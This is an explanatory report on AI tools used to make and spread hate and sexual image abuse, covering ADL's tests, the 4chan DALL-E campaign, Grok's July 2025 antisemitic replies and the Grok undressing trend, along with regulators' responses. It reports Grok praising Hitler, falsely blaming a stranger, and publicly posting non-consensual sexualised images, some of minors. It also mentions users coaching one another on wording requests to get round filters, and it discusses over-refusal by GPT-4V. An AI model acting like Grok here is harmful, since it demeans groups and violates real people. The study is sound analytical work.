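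The increase in OpenAI's refusals from zero to 30 may overstate its progress, because ADL had sent the company some of the prompts after an earlier test, and Sora 2 refused several of those.

Some of the assistants in ADL's 2026 comparison also produced written propaganda in response to fairly simple requests. They wrote YouTube scripts claiming that Jewish-controlled banks caused economic collapses.

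### The 4chan campaign of October 2023

People were mass-producing such material two years before ADL's video test. In early October 2023, Microsoft made OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 available to everyone through Bing (Fortune, 2023). Within days, users of the anonymous message board 4chan had organised a campaign to flood the internet with racist pictures made with the tool. 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images*, which first reported the campaign, quotes the invitation to join: "We're making propaganda for fun."

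Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) describes some of the results. One picture showed dark-skinned immigrants with knives chasing a white woman with a Scandinavian flag behind her. In another, someone forced a crying Pepe the Frog to take a vaccine at gunpoint. Users of 4chan's politics board and of 8kun, another fringe site, shared a guide to making these images, and a white supremacist writer promoted the guide.

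Bellingcat counted 254 posts on 4chan's politics board in the first days of October that gave the tool's address. Media Matters, an American media watchdog, found hundreds of posts linking to the tool, with more than 100,000 replies, many containing what looked like an AI image. These counts don't measure how many separate images were made or how many people saw them elsewhere. The board's readers were probably already receptive to the memes' message. Microsoft said it was investigating.

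### Whether cheap production raises exposure

The number of hateful memes can rise steeply without people seeing hateful memes more often, because a thousand new versions of the teaspoon cat might only get views that the old versions would have had.

Moderation is one reason to doubt this. GNET (2023), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, warned after the 4chan campaign that people could now make endless variations of one image and overwhelm moderators. Suppose moderators can remove 900 hateful posts a day before many people see them. If users post 1,000, 100 get through. If AI tools double that to 2,000 and the moderators work no faster, 1,100 get through, which is eleven times as many. GNET expected platforms to rely more on AI to detect the images, but AI still misses some coded ones.

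In *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), CyberWell, a non-profit that reports antisemitic posts to platforms, confirmed 307 AI-made examples from January 2025 to February 2026. They had more than 30 million views in total, an average of about 98,000 each. Analysts found the posts by searching for antisemitic keywords, so the average is weak evidence of the reach of a typical AI meme, which probably has few views and may contain no keyword.

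Instagram carried a quarter of these posts but had 65% of the engagement, so an Instagram post drew, on average, between five and six times as much engagement as a post elsewhere. As with the large cascades on Twitter, a few posts in the right place can matter more than the total number of posts.

Platforms removed 63.5% of the examples, with removal rates ranging from 88% on TikTok to 28% on YouTube and 20% on X. Many violent posts had hundreds of thousands of views by then. The posts that stayed up were typically coded, joking or labeled with a tag such as "#satire".

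Almost all the posts (98.4%) dated from June 2025 or later, which CyberWell attributes to a sharp rise in AI-made antisemitism. A researcher quoted in The Algemeiner's *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (2025) similarly said that the volume and sophistication of extremists' AI material had grown dramatically since 2022. Neither observation shows whether people see more hateful memes overall, because both leave out memes made by hand. If the same users would otherwise have drawn their own and got as many views, AI has not increased total exposure. A better test would compare views of all hateful memes on a platform, AI-made or not, before and after the release of a new tool.

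Seeing hateful memes may also lead people to make more of them, which exposes more people in turn. In OpenAI's Sora app, viewers could remix a video with a new prompt, so they could make their own version almost at once, without finding a template or learning to edit. Briefly's *Antisemitic AI-Generated Videos Flood OpenAI's New Sora 2 App* describes a clip in which a Hasidic man dives for a coin and runs off with it. The clip had nearly 11,000 likes by 17 October 2025, and users had widely remixed it.

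### Discussing, transforming and promoting

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows models to describe or quote hateful material to analyse it or teach about it. They may not write content that demeans people for traits such as race or religion, or that praises or aids violent extremism. In one example, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites and an explanation of why it is harmful. A good answer quotes one line, labels it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people. OpenAI counts the same quotation without the criticism as a violation.

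An assistant should therefore explain the teaspoon cat to a teacher who uploads it with the thread where pupils posted it. A good explanation would say that the picture is harmless by itself but in this thread means that Ruritanians steal, and would say how confident the assistant is in that reading.

If a pupil shares the same thread and asks for five more versions with other animals, the assistant should decline, even though none of the pictures would look hateful alone. OpenAI treats forbidden content in disguise, for example in cipher, the same as if it were undisguised. This helps only if the assistant recognises the code, so a user who asks for a magpie counting forks and doesn't mention Ruritania will probably get the image.

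The pupil might instead ask for a caption and hashtags to spread the original cat meme to more people. The assistant should refuse this too, because the thread has already shown what the cat means and the new text would promote it. Adding "just a joke" would not make the caption acceptable. In OpenAI's example, a recruitment pamphlet for the terrorist group ISIS is still a violation when the model first disowns the pamphlet's views. The model can offer to explain how such pamphlets work and what the warning signs are.

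OpenAI makes an exception for material that the user supplies. Its models should translate, summarise, classify or correct such text even when they would not have written it, as long as they add nothing harmful. The exception covers what OpenAI calls sensitive content, and its rules on hate and extremism appear under that heading. OpenAI reasons that transforming material the user already has adds very little risk.

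This is convincing when the user is the only reader. A Ruritanian who wants to know what people in a thread are saying about her needs an accurate translation, insults included. But much of a meme's harm comes from reaching people who don't already have it. Translating the cat's caption for a German forum would give the meme a new audience. Even correcting its spelling might make it slightly easier to share, and a slight increase in R can add many posts.

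The exception's literal wording allows both the translation and the correction. But an assistant that knows the user plans to post the result has no good reason to help with either, because the fact that the user supplied the material justifies only giving it back to that user. OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when the purpose is unclear, so some propagandists will get their translation. OpenAI limits the exception to information, which means an assistant with access to the user's account could not use it to justify posting the meme.

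The exception also fits poorly with ADL's scoring. The six assistants did worst when ADL asked them to summarise documents, and one fault was that they repeated arguments for hateful theories without criticism. Under OpenAI's rule, an assistant should faithfully summarise whatever the user supplies. An assistant could satisfy both by adding a sentence to the summary on what is false in the document, though a moderator with 500 such documents to read might prefer to turn that sentence off.

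### What refusals cost

Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4V, then OpenAI's most advanced model for images, refused most questions about hateful memes. These refusals were one of two reasons they graded 11,900 answers by hand, which took each of the three graders more than 100 hours. GPT-4V would probably have refused most questions about these memes from a moderator or a history teacher too.

ADL's video test cannot measure how often the tools turn down legitimate requests, because all 50 prompts referred to hateful or extremist material. A fairer test would pair each prompt with a similar but legitimate one. For example, it could pair ADL's request for a video of a Jewish man operating a weather machine with a request for a short documentary on where that conspiracy theory came from.

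OpenAI treats unnecessary refusal as a fault. One example it gives is a model that won't write a paragraph criticising "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people. Models that react to keywords are prone to this error, because people who criticise hatred use many of the same words as people who spread it. Such a model could refuse to help with a lesson on Nazi propaganda but agree to draw the teaspoon cat.

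Satire is harder to judge. CyberWell's examples show that people label sincere hatred as satire, so an assistant cannot rely on the label. It can look at who the joke targets. For example, a sequel in which the cat finds the missing spoons in its own drawer would make fun of the accusers.

Assistants can also help people answer hateful memes. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (Van and Wu, 2025) presents a system that replaces the hateful words or images in a meme so that the result is harmless and still makes sense. Van and Wu report that it works well by human standards of hate speech. Coded memes would be a harder test. If the system changed the caption to "Ready for guests!" but kept the cat, most people would see nothing wrong, but the forum's regulars would still recognise the insult.

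An assistant can also argue with the idea behind the meme. The Forward reports that DebunkBot, a model designed to counter antisemitic conspiracy theories, reduced antisemitic tendencies among its users, and the experiment by Rabb and colleagues also reduced belief in such theories. These conversations address explicit claims, so the assistant would first have to state the claim that the meme's joke hides. Once a user accepts that the cat accuses Ruritanians of stealing, the assistant can discuss whether they steal more than anyone else.

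A counter-meme, like a public warning, can introduce the original to people who haven't seen it, so the sequel with the drawer would suit only a school where most pupils already know the cat.

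## Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

"Every damn time" is another coded phrase. Wired's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) explains that neo-Nazis have used it to harass Jewish people online. They usually post it next to a Jewish surname to suggest that Jews are behind whatever has gone wrong. On 8 July 2025, Grok repeatedly used the phrase in public replies on X and also praised Hitler.

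### From a question about a video to praise for Hitler

Elon Musk, who owned both X and Grok's developer, xAI, announced on 4 July that Grok was much improved. That weekend xAI edited Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each question. The new instructions were to assume that opinions from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

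The best-known exchange began, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update*, when someone posted a screenshot of a TikTok video in which a woman responded to a crude comment about women in the military. Another user asked Grok only who she was. Grok replied that she was Cindy Steinberg and was celebrating the deaths of white children in floods in Texas, and it added the catchphrase about her surname.

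An account called Cindy Steinberg had described the dead children as "future fascists", but Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, calls it a troll account. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what looks like the same video to 2021 and found no sign that the woman was connected to the account. Grok had therefore blamed a stranger for the posts, as well as insulting Jews.

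When users asked what the remark about the surname meant, Grok called it a reference to a "pattern-noticing meme" about Jewish names in left-wing activism, CBS News reports. Grok explained the phrase correctly but presented the prejudice as an observation.

Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, approvingly drew attention to the posts. In the replies, a user asked Grok which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem", meaning Jews, and Grok chose Hitler. When asked what Hitler would do, Grok described camps and called them effective. It also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character.

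xAI says staff noticed the problem that morning. They switched Grok off on X at about 3.13 pm Pacific time, and X deleted many of the posts. xAI apologised late on 11 July.

### Which instructions xAI blamed

xAI did not blame the published weekend edit. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports its explanation, which is that a separate code update at about 11 pm on 7 July had brought back old instructions and left them active for 16 hours. The company experimented with the wording and identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "politically correct" people. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human, be engaging and not repeat what the post already said.

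A language model writes a reply by continuing the text it receives, which here included the instructions and the thread. In a thread full of abuse, more abuse matches the tone best. The line about offence removed a reason to avoid abuse, and the line against repetition probably made Grok's replies more extreme than the posts above them. xAI acknowledged that the instructions made Grok reinforce hate speech already in the thread and favour engaging answers over its values.

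Two other restored lines may have contributed, although xAI didn't blame them. One required Grok to mention any news related to the post, which could explain why it brought up the Texas floods when asked about a woman in a video. The other prohibited links and citations, so readers could not see what Grok based the identification on.

Some of the hatred also seems to have come from outside the thread. Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), summarising *Rolling Stone*, says Grok had apparently absorbed a large amount of antisemitic abuse aimed at the Steinberg account. If so, Grok repeated insults from people angry about the floods to people discussing something else.

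### Why a public reply feeds itself

A private assistant with the same three lines would also have given bad answers, but in the tone of the person asking, and only that person would have seen them. On X, a user who had asked a neutral question got an answer in a tone set by strangers. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of Grok's image edits, points out that a single interaction with a public assistant can combine the request, the intent behind it and the spread of the result.

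Grok's answer then becomes part of the thread that Grok reads when the next person asks it something. People can also share the answer elsewhere. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* describes a user showing Grok a screenshot of its own earlier post. Onlookers also learn from each hateful reply that Grok will write such things, which encourages more of them to try.

The reproduction number can describe this loop, with requests in place of reposts. Suppose each hateful reply prompts 1.5 more requests on average. If Grok always complies, the replies multiply until people lose interest or the company intervenes. If it refuses nine requests in ten, each hateful reply leads to only 0.15 more, and the expected total is about 1.2 replies, including the first. Refusing most requests can therefore stop a public loop, although one determined user in a private chat can keep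 asking until the tenth attempt works.

### How many people saw the posts

There is no reliable count of the total views of Grok's antisemitic posts. A screenshot in Gizmodo's *'Round Them Up'* shows view counts for one exchange, in which a far-right user asked for more examples of Jews being to blame. The question had 24,600 views. Grok's answer, posted about an hour earlier, had 94,000, roughly 2,000 times as many as an ordinary Grok reply.

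In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), 16 members of the US Congress say that Grok repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. At 44 views each, 100 replies would total 4,400 views, less than 5% of the views of that single answer. A few posts that reached big audiences probably account for most of the exposure, as with other large cascades.

Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *When AI Echoes Hate* reports that 5.8 million accounts had tagged Grok in 44 million posts since early March. Grok answered about 40% of all these posts, but 97% of those about antisemitism, Jewish culture or Israel, so someone trying to provoke an antisemitic reply was almost certain to get an answer of some kind. These counts may be unreliable, because the paper also reports 45 trillion impressions for the tagged posts, or about a million each, which is not credible.

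Screenshots of the posts spread quickly on X and remained after the posts were deleted, and news reports quoted the worst lines in full. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists 34 reports of the episode. Many people learned the catchphrase from the coverage, but the coverage also explained what it meant, which makes it less useful as a code. The number of reports does not measure whether anyone became more prejudiced or just more disgusted with Grok.

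### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

Two months earlier, on 14 May, Grok spent a few hours answering unrelated questions by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that falsely claims white farmers there are victims of an organised campaign of killing. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that got such an answer when it asked about a player's statistics. In another baseball thread, Grok called the claim "highly debated", though it added that South African courts had rejected it.

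xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3.15 am, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within hours and that someone deleted many of them.

In May, an instruction made Grok bring up South African farmers whatever the thread was about. The July instructions instead affected how Grok replied, and the hateful content came from users. The May fault was easier to spot, because a paragraph about farmers is clearly out of place under a question about baseball, while an antisemitic reply doesn't stand out in an antisemitic thread. Users also had less opportunity to exploit the May fault, since Grok kept returning to the same topic.

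Also in mid-May, Grok said it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had killed about six million Jews. In February, users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee for the instruction. July was therefore at least the third time in five months that xAI had traced an embarrassing answer to Grok's instructions.

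### What xAI changed, and what happened next

After the May episode, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists two further measures: a check to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers 24 hours a day.

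Publishing a model's prompts is a useful safeguard only if they contain everything the model is told. xAI's published prompts had some value, because they let The Verge report the new instruction on 7 July, the day before the outburst, in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. But the lines xAI later blamed had entered through separate code. Gruber (2025) relays the programmer Simon Willison's criticism that one of those lines was a gap in the company's transparency.

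In July, xAI deleted the restored lines, replayed the threads that had triggered Grok's posts, added more monitoring and promised to publish Grok's new prompt. It had removed the "politically incorrect" instruction on 8 July, but it was back within about a week. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised prompt also instructed Grok to treat X users as biased. This addresses the loop more directly, because it instructs Grok to be skeptical of the posts in a thread.

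The posts could also influence answers in private chats with Grok 4, the model xAI released on 9 July. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the earlier posts and answered "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of the problem and the instruction it added, that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of "past Grok", Musk or xAI.

A similar but milder incident followed in November 2025, when Grok began praising Musk extravagantly, for example by ranking him above leading athletes for fitness. Users noticed and asked for increasingly ridiculous comparisons. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting". In July, he had similarly said that Grok was too compliant and too easy to manipulate.

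### How governments reacted

Turkey and Poland responded within days, largely over insults to their leaders. A Turkish court ordered a block on Grok after it produced offensive material about President Erdoğan and the country's founder, Atatürk. Poland's digital minister asked the European Union to investigate after Grok posted obscene attacks on Prime Minister Donald Tusk and other politicians.

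The American letter, which members of both parties signed on 21 July, focused on antisemitism. It asked what tests xAI had run before the May and July updates, and whether those tests had shown any warning signs. The US government's purchasing agency dropped a plan to give its staff Grok, but the Defense Department included xAI in its AI contracts the same month. Federal agencies later gained access to Grok under a separate agreement.

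### A few bad lines or a standing risk

xAI's explanation treats July as a fault in a few lines of instruction, separate from the underlying model. Experience with prompts makes this plausible. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that explains what AI can do, told Fortune (2025) that editing a system prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly without a full update. Grok had also been reading hostile threads since March without producing an outburst on this scale, so exposure to the crowd cannot be the whole cause.

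The timing doesn't fit perfectly, though, because Gizmodo had noted antisemitic answers the previous weekend, before the code update that xAI blamed. The published edit might explain some of those answers, but Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, a senior fellow at the American Immigration Council, said that Grok had used the catchphrase hundreds of times and that this was not new (Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*).

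Musk also undercut the company's account. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the foundation model level (Maginative, 2025). Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* discusses another possibility, that xAI had quietly deployed Grok 4 on X before announcing it. The evidence is only suggestive. Grok had answered one question as though it were Musk, and Grok 4 was known to consult Musk's posts.

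Beacken and Becker, who research antisemitic language, argue that Grok reflects X rather than malfunctioning. A precedent is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users baited into praising Hitler within a day of its release in 2016. X users can influence Grok immediately through the threads it replies to, and slowly through their posts, which are part of its training data. In June 2025, Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train Grok on, and received falsehoods such as the claim that second-hand smoke does not exist.

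The restored lines best explain why the outburst peaked when it did, but they contained no catchphrase and no mention of Jews. Those came from users and from what the model had already learned, so deleting the lines removes one trigger but not the hateful material. Grok also came last in ADL's comparison, which ran from August to October 2025. This suggests a weakness that remained after the lines were deleted, although ADL questioned the models directly instead of in hostile threads. An instruction to match the user's tone is reasonable in a private chat, and a company could easily add it to a public assistant again to make the replies friendlier.

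Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the July threads to several models, with and without the three lines. If only Grok produced antisemitic replies, and only with the lines, xAI's explanation would be largely right. Researchers could also check whether Grok echoed hostile threads outside those 16 hours by using *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of 182,707 public threads from March to October 2025, though replies that X deleted early may be missing.

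## Trends made with image tools: the intruder prank and the Grok undressing trend

Two trends that followed Grok's antisemitic replies of July 2025 used pictures that few participants could have made without AI, whereas anyone could have written the replies. In the first trend, people frightened their families with pictures of a fake intruder. In the second, people had Grok sexualise photographs of real people in public replies on X.

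### A fake intruder at home

In autumn 2025, people used AI to add a homeless man to photos of their own homes. They sent the picture to a parent or partner as if he were really there, recorded the panicked reaction and posted it, mostly on TikTok. Police1, an American news site for police officers, lists Google's Gemini, Snapchat's AI filters and a template in the video editor CapCut among the tools they used. Someone skilled with photo-editing software could have made such pictures years earlier, but few teenagers would have spent an evening editing a photo for a short prank.

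*'AI homeless man prank' on social media prompts concern from local authorities* reports that one woman's video of her husband's reaction got more than five million likes. Some users posted tutorials, and TikTok's main hashtag for the prank had over 1,200 videos, about one for every 4,200 likes on that clip. So very few of the people who enjoyed the prank posted their own version, though others will have played it without posting.

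Some of the victims called the police. Officers in Round Rock, Texas, traced two emergency calls in early October to teenagers playing the prank on their parents. NewsNation's *What is the ‘AI homeless man prank’?* cites a *New York Times* report that police in at least four states had received such calls. The OECD's public record of AI incidents lists cases in which police responded to hoaxes in Ireland (*AI-Generated Home Intruder Prank Causes Emergency Service Disruption in Ireland*, 2025) and to similar pictures in China (*AI-Generated Prank Images Cause Police Response and Public Resource Waste in China*, 2025). Nobody seems to have counted the calls. Even a few can be dangerous, because police give high priority to reports of a home invasion, especially one involving children, and officers arrive expecting a real intruder.

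Najib (2025) reports in *Police departments issue warnings on AI 'homeless man' prank* that police in Michigan, New York and Wisconsin warned the public about it. These warnings were better justified than the ones about Momo because the prank was real and already popular, and because the warnings also reached its possible victims. A parent who has heard of the prank is harder to fool, even if their child learns of it from the same news report.

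Nearly all the harm in this trend happens when someone sends the picture. A stranger who later watches the clip on TikTok is not hurt by it, but may copy the prank. In terms of the three quantities, AI tools raised the number of items made, and TikTok supplied the views, which led more people to make their own.

### How the undressing trend grew

xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content on Grok's own website in August 2025. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a briefing from a European non-profit, describes how X users then increasingly asked Grok's public account to undress people in photographs, and how this escalated throughout December. At the end of that month, Grok gained a feature for editing images on X.

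Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted two joke pictures of this kind, one of them of himself. In the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from that date, about 14 times the 311,762 in the nine days before. Musk's posts probably caused much of the increase, since the largest cascades of sharing usually include one post that reaches a very large audience directly. But the editing feature was only about two days old, so part of the increase may have come from people discovering it for themselves.

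Each use of Grok also exposed other people to the trend. In AI Forensics' sample, 95% of the posts that tagged Grok were replies to other people's posts. Grok published its picture in the same thread, where the person in the photograph, their followers and anyone else reading could see it. The Guardian reports that users coached one another on how to word their requests. As with the hateful replies in July, newcomers could see that Grok complied, then copy the wording and get a result without leaving the page.

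According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a person who wanted such a picture previously had to find a suitable tool, upload a photograph, make the picture in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, a single public reply replaced all these steps.

X also gained from the traffic. On 6 January its head of product announced that engagement was the highest in the company's history, though he did not mention the images.

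### Counting the images

Several groups estimated how many of Grok's pictures were sexualised, using different samples and definitions.

| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, sorted by two AI models, with some checked by hand | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| CCDH | A random 20,000 of the 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million |
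| AI Forensics | 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, collected without filtering for content | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin | About 500 posts | Nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors |

The first two results are compatible because the *Times* counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, while CCDH also counted men and children and included swimwear in its definition.

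None of the three large counts shows how many people were victims. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the pictures may show users who asked Grok to edit photographs of themselves, though later data suggest this was uncommon. In the *Bunny Suit* study, which covers February and March, only 57 of 1,526 requests came from someone who claimed to be the person in the picture.

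CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, or 0.5%, which implies about 23,000 in total. The range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000 allowing for sampling error but not for mistakes in judging age. AI Forensics' figure of 2% is higher because it includes every picture of someone who appeared to be under 18, however they were dressed.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Even the lower end of CCDH's range is appalling for 11 days, but Vergnolle overstates the finding. CCDH gave 23,000 as its central estimate, not a minimum, and its category was broader than many legal definitions.

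Grok posted sexualised images of women on a new scale. Conger and colleagues compare its output with that of Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. In nine days, Grok posted about forty times as many images as the forum had videos. The comparison is loose because a video takes more work than a still picture.

### What X's restrictions achieved

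In its first official response, on 3 January, X blamed users. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that the company threatened to suspend their accounts but announced no changes to Grok. Two restrictions followed.

| Date | Restriction | Measured change | What stayed possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Only paying users could create images through Grok's account on X | Far fewer images; paying users' share rose from 22% to virtually all | The same edits for paying users; free use of Grok's separate app |
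| 14 January | Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users | Images of people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10% | Slightly less revealing edits; sexual content on Grok's app and website |

If paying users had carried on as before and nobody else had subscribed, the first restriction would have cut the number of images by 78%. But the restriction came after the trend had peaked, so some of the decline would have happened anyway. The company Peryton Intelligence counted the most requests, 199,612, on 2 January, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*.

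On the day the paywall took effect, Belanger (2026) reported in *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing* that free users could still edit images. Common Sense Media (2026) argued that charging for a feature that had produced illegal images, instead of removing it, put profit before children's safety. X's parent company said that payment would deter anonymous abuse.

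X probably began the second restriction before announcing it. AI Forensics measured the drop to under 10% on 13 and 14 January. A paywall should reduce the number of images without greatly changing what they show, so the lower share suggests that X had already made Grok refuse more requests. DW reports that X also promised to block such images for all users in countries where they are illegal.

The *Bunny Suit* study collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026. An AI model searched the 50,041 usable conversations in which Grok had made an image, and a person checked everything the model flagged. In 3.05% of those 50,041 conversations, Grok still complied with a user's explicit request for an intimate image of a real person. Excluding requests from people who claimed to be the subject, the figure is 2.94%.

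The difference between AI Forensics' 53% and this study's 3% does not show that the share fell, because AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal attire, whereas this study counted only explicit requests about real people. The researchers have no figures of their own from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether such use rose or fell, but it continued throughout the five weeks. This is partly because many requests asked for small changes that seem innocent individually, so a filter has to check the whole conversation and the photograph as well as the latest message.

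The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active made a fifth of the requests. If X had blocked each account after its first case, it would have prevented the other 687 cases, or 45%, provided that nobody opened a new account. The true proportion could be higher, because the researchers saw only a sample of each user's requests.

### Regulators and courts

French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. On 12 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom began an inquiry. California's attorney general followed on 14 January, and the European Commission opened a formal case against X early in the year.

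The main dispute is about who is responsible. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and in July xAI sued a user over sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). But a user who uploads a picture has already made it, while the company's own software made and published these images. AI Forensics points out that users needed no tricks to get them, so the company could have foreseen them.

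The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It covers X but, according to AI Forensics, not Grok's separate website and apps. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or closely related to it, but none of the company's three annual risk reports did. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. As of 3 December 2026, the European Commission had still not reached a decision.

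In October, Ofcom's investigation moved to the stage of deciding whether X broke the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also reports that Reuters had found Grok was still sexualising pictures of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

In the United States, Minnesota's ban on tools that create such images took effect on 1 August. A judge refused to suspend the law while xAI challenges it, although the federal government supported the company (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies on 23 November. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was itself unlawful (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).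 Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 per violation. Those cases are unresolved.

Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) summarises a lawsuit by a website founder who says that Grok publicly posted sexualised pictures of her underneath her own photograph. She alleges that when she reported them, X at first hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. No court has yet tested these claims.

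Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that create intimate images of real people without their consent. Providers must build in adequate safeguards or stay out of the market, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026). The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). One day is too soon to judge the law, but the *Bunny Suit* paper cites work by Cuevas and Ribeiro, who found that a new US regulation did not suppress activity on three forums where people made such images. The ban may affect Grok more than the sites designed for this purpose, because a large company with users, advertisers and offices in Europe has more to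 lose than an anonymous website.

### Two ways of lowering the cost

AI made it cheaper to take part in both trends, but their pictures reached an audience in different ways.

| | Intruder prank | Undressing trend |
|---|---|---|
| Where people made the picture | In a private app | In a public thread on X |
| Who published it | The prankster, on another app | Grok, automatically |
| Who was harmed | The person deceived, and emergency services | The person in the photograph |
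| What AI changed | Items made | Items made and spread per item |

To carry out the intruder prank, a person had to make a picture, fool someone, film the reaction and post it. These steps limited how fast the prank could grow, and most pranksters had a victim who could later laugh or complain to them directly. A stranger on X could join the Grok undressing trend in seconds and never meet the person in the photograph.

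Most of Grok's pictures probably had small audiences, as its text replies do. If 3 million pictures had each received 44 views, the median for those replies in spring 2025, the total would have been about 130 million views. Nobody has published the real figure. The number of views is also a poor measure of harm to the person in the photograph, because 44 views by colleagues and relatives in her own thread may be worse for her than a million by strangers.

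### Sora and the stunt that nobody performed

OpenAI's Sora app also put the tool and the audience in one place, by combining a video generator with a social feed. Common Sense Media (2025) rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers in October 2025. The group found that users could create videos of risky behaviour, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts in a cheerful, playful style, without safety warnings or information about where to get help.

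A generated clip of a dare going well could make the dare look safer than it is. In the cascade model, the clip would count as one more person choosing to take the risk, even though nobody did, so two convincing fakes could start a run of copying. A fake can also leave out the failures that real clips sometimes show. But a teenager who only wants attention can now get it by faking a dare instead of touching a live socket. Common Sense Media assessed the app itself, so its findings cannot show which effect is larger.

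Sora's "cameo" feature created a risk closer to the one on X. Teenagers could upload their face and voice as a cameo and let others use it in new videos. Friends could then put the teenagers in scenes they had never agreed to, and people could easily get round the measures against downloading. Parents could switch off the personalised feed, continuous scrolling and direct messages, but could not see what their children made or who had their cameo.

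### Refusing, labelling, delaying and keeping output private

Refusal has the best supporting evidence. The share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell by at least four-fifths within about two weeks, and the later study suggests that explicit requests succeeded in only a small minority of image conversations. These figures don't show how many people moved to Grok's app or another tool when the public account refused them. Even if many did, their pictures no longer appeared automatically under the victim's post.

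Refusing the intruder prank would be harder than refusing the undressing trend. Adding a person to a photograph of a living room is an ordinary request, and the tool has no access to the message the user will send with the picture. A company could block the trend's usual character once it became known, but users could choose a different stranger.

Labels suit the prank much better than the undressing trend, because the prank works only if the victim believes the picture. A visible mark that survives a screenshot could give a frightened parent a reason to doubt the picture before calling the police. Since 2 December, the EU has also required providers of older AI systems to add machine-readable marks to their output, but these will help the parent only if the messaging app detects them and displays a warning. Labels offer little protection against the undressing trend, because everyone in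 the thread already knew that Grok had made the picture, and the humiliation doesn't depend on anyone thinking it is real. No study has measured the effect of labels on either trend.

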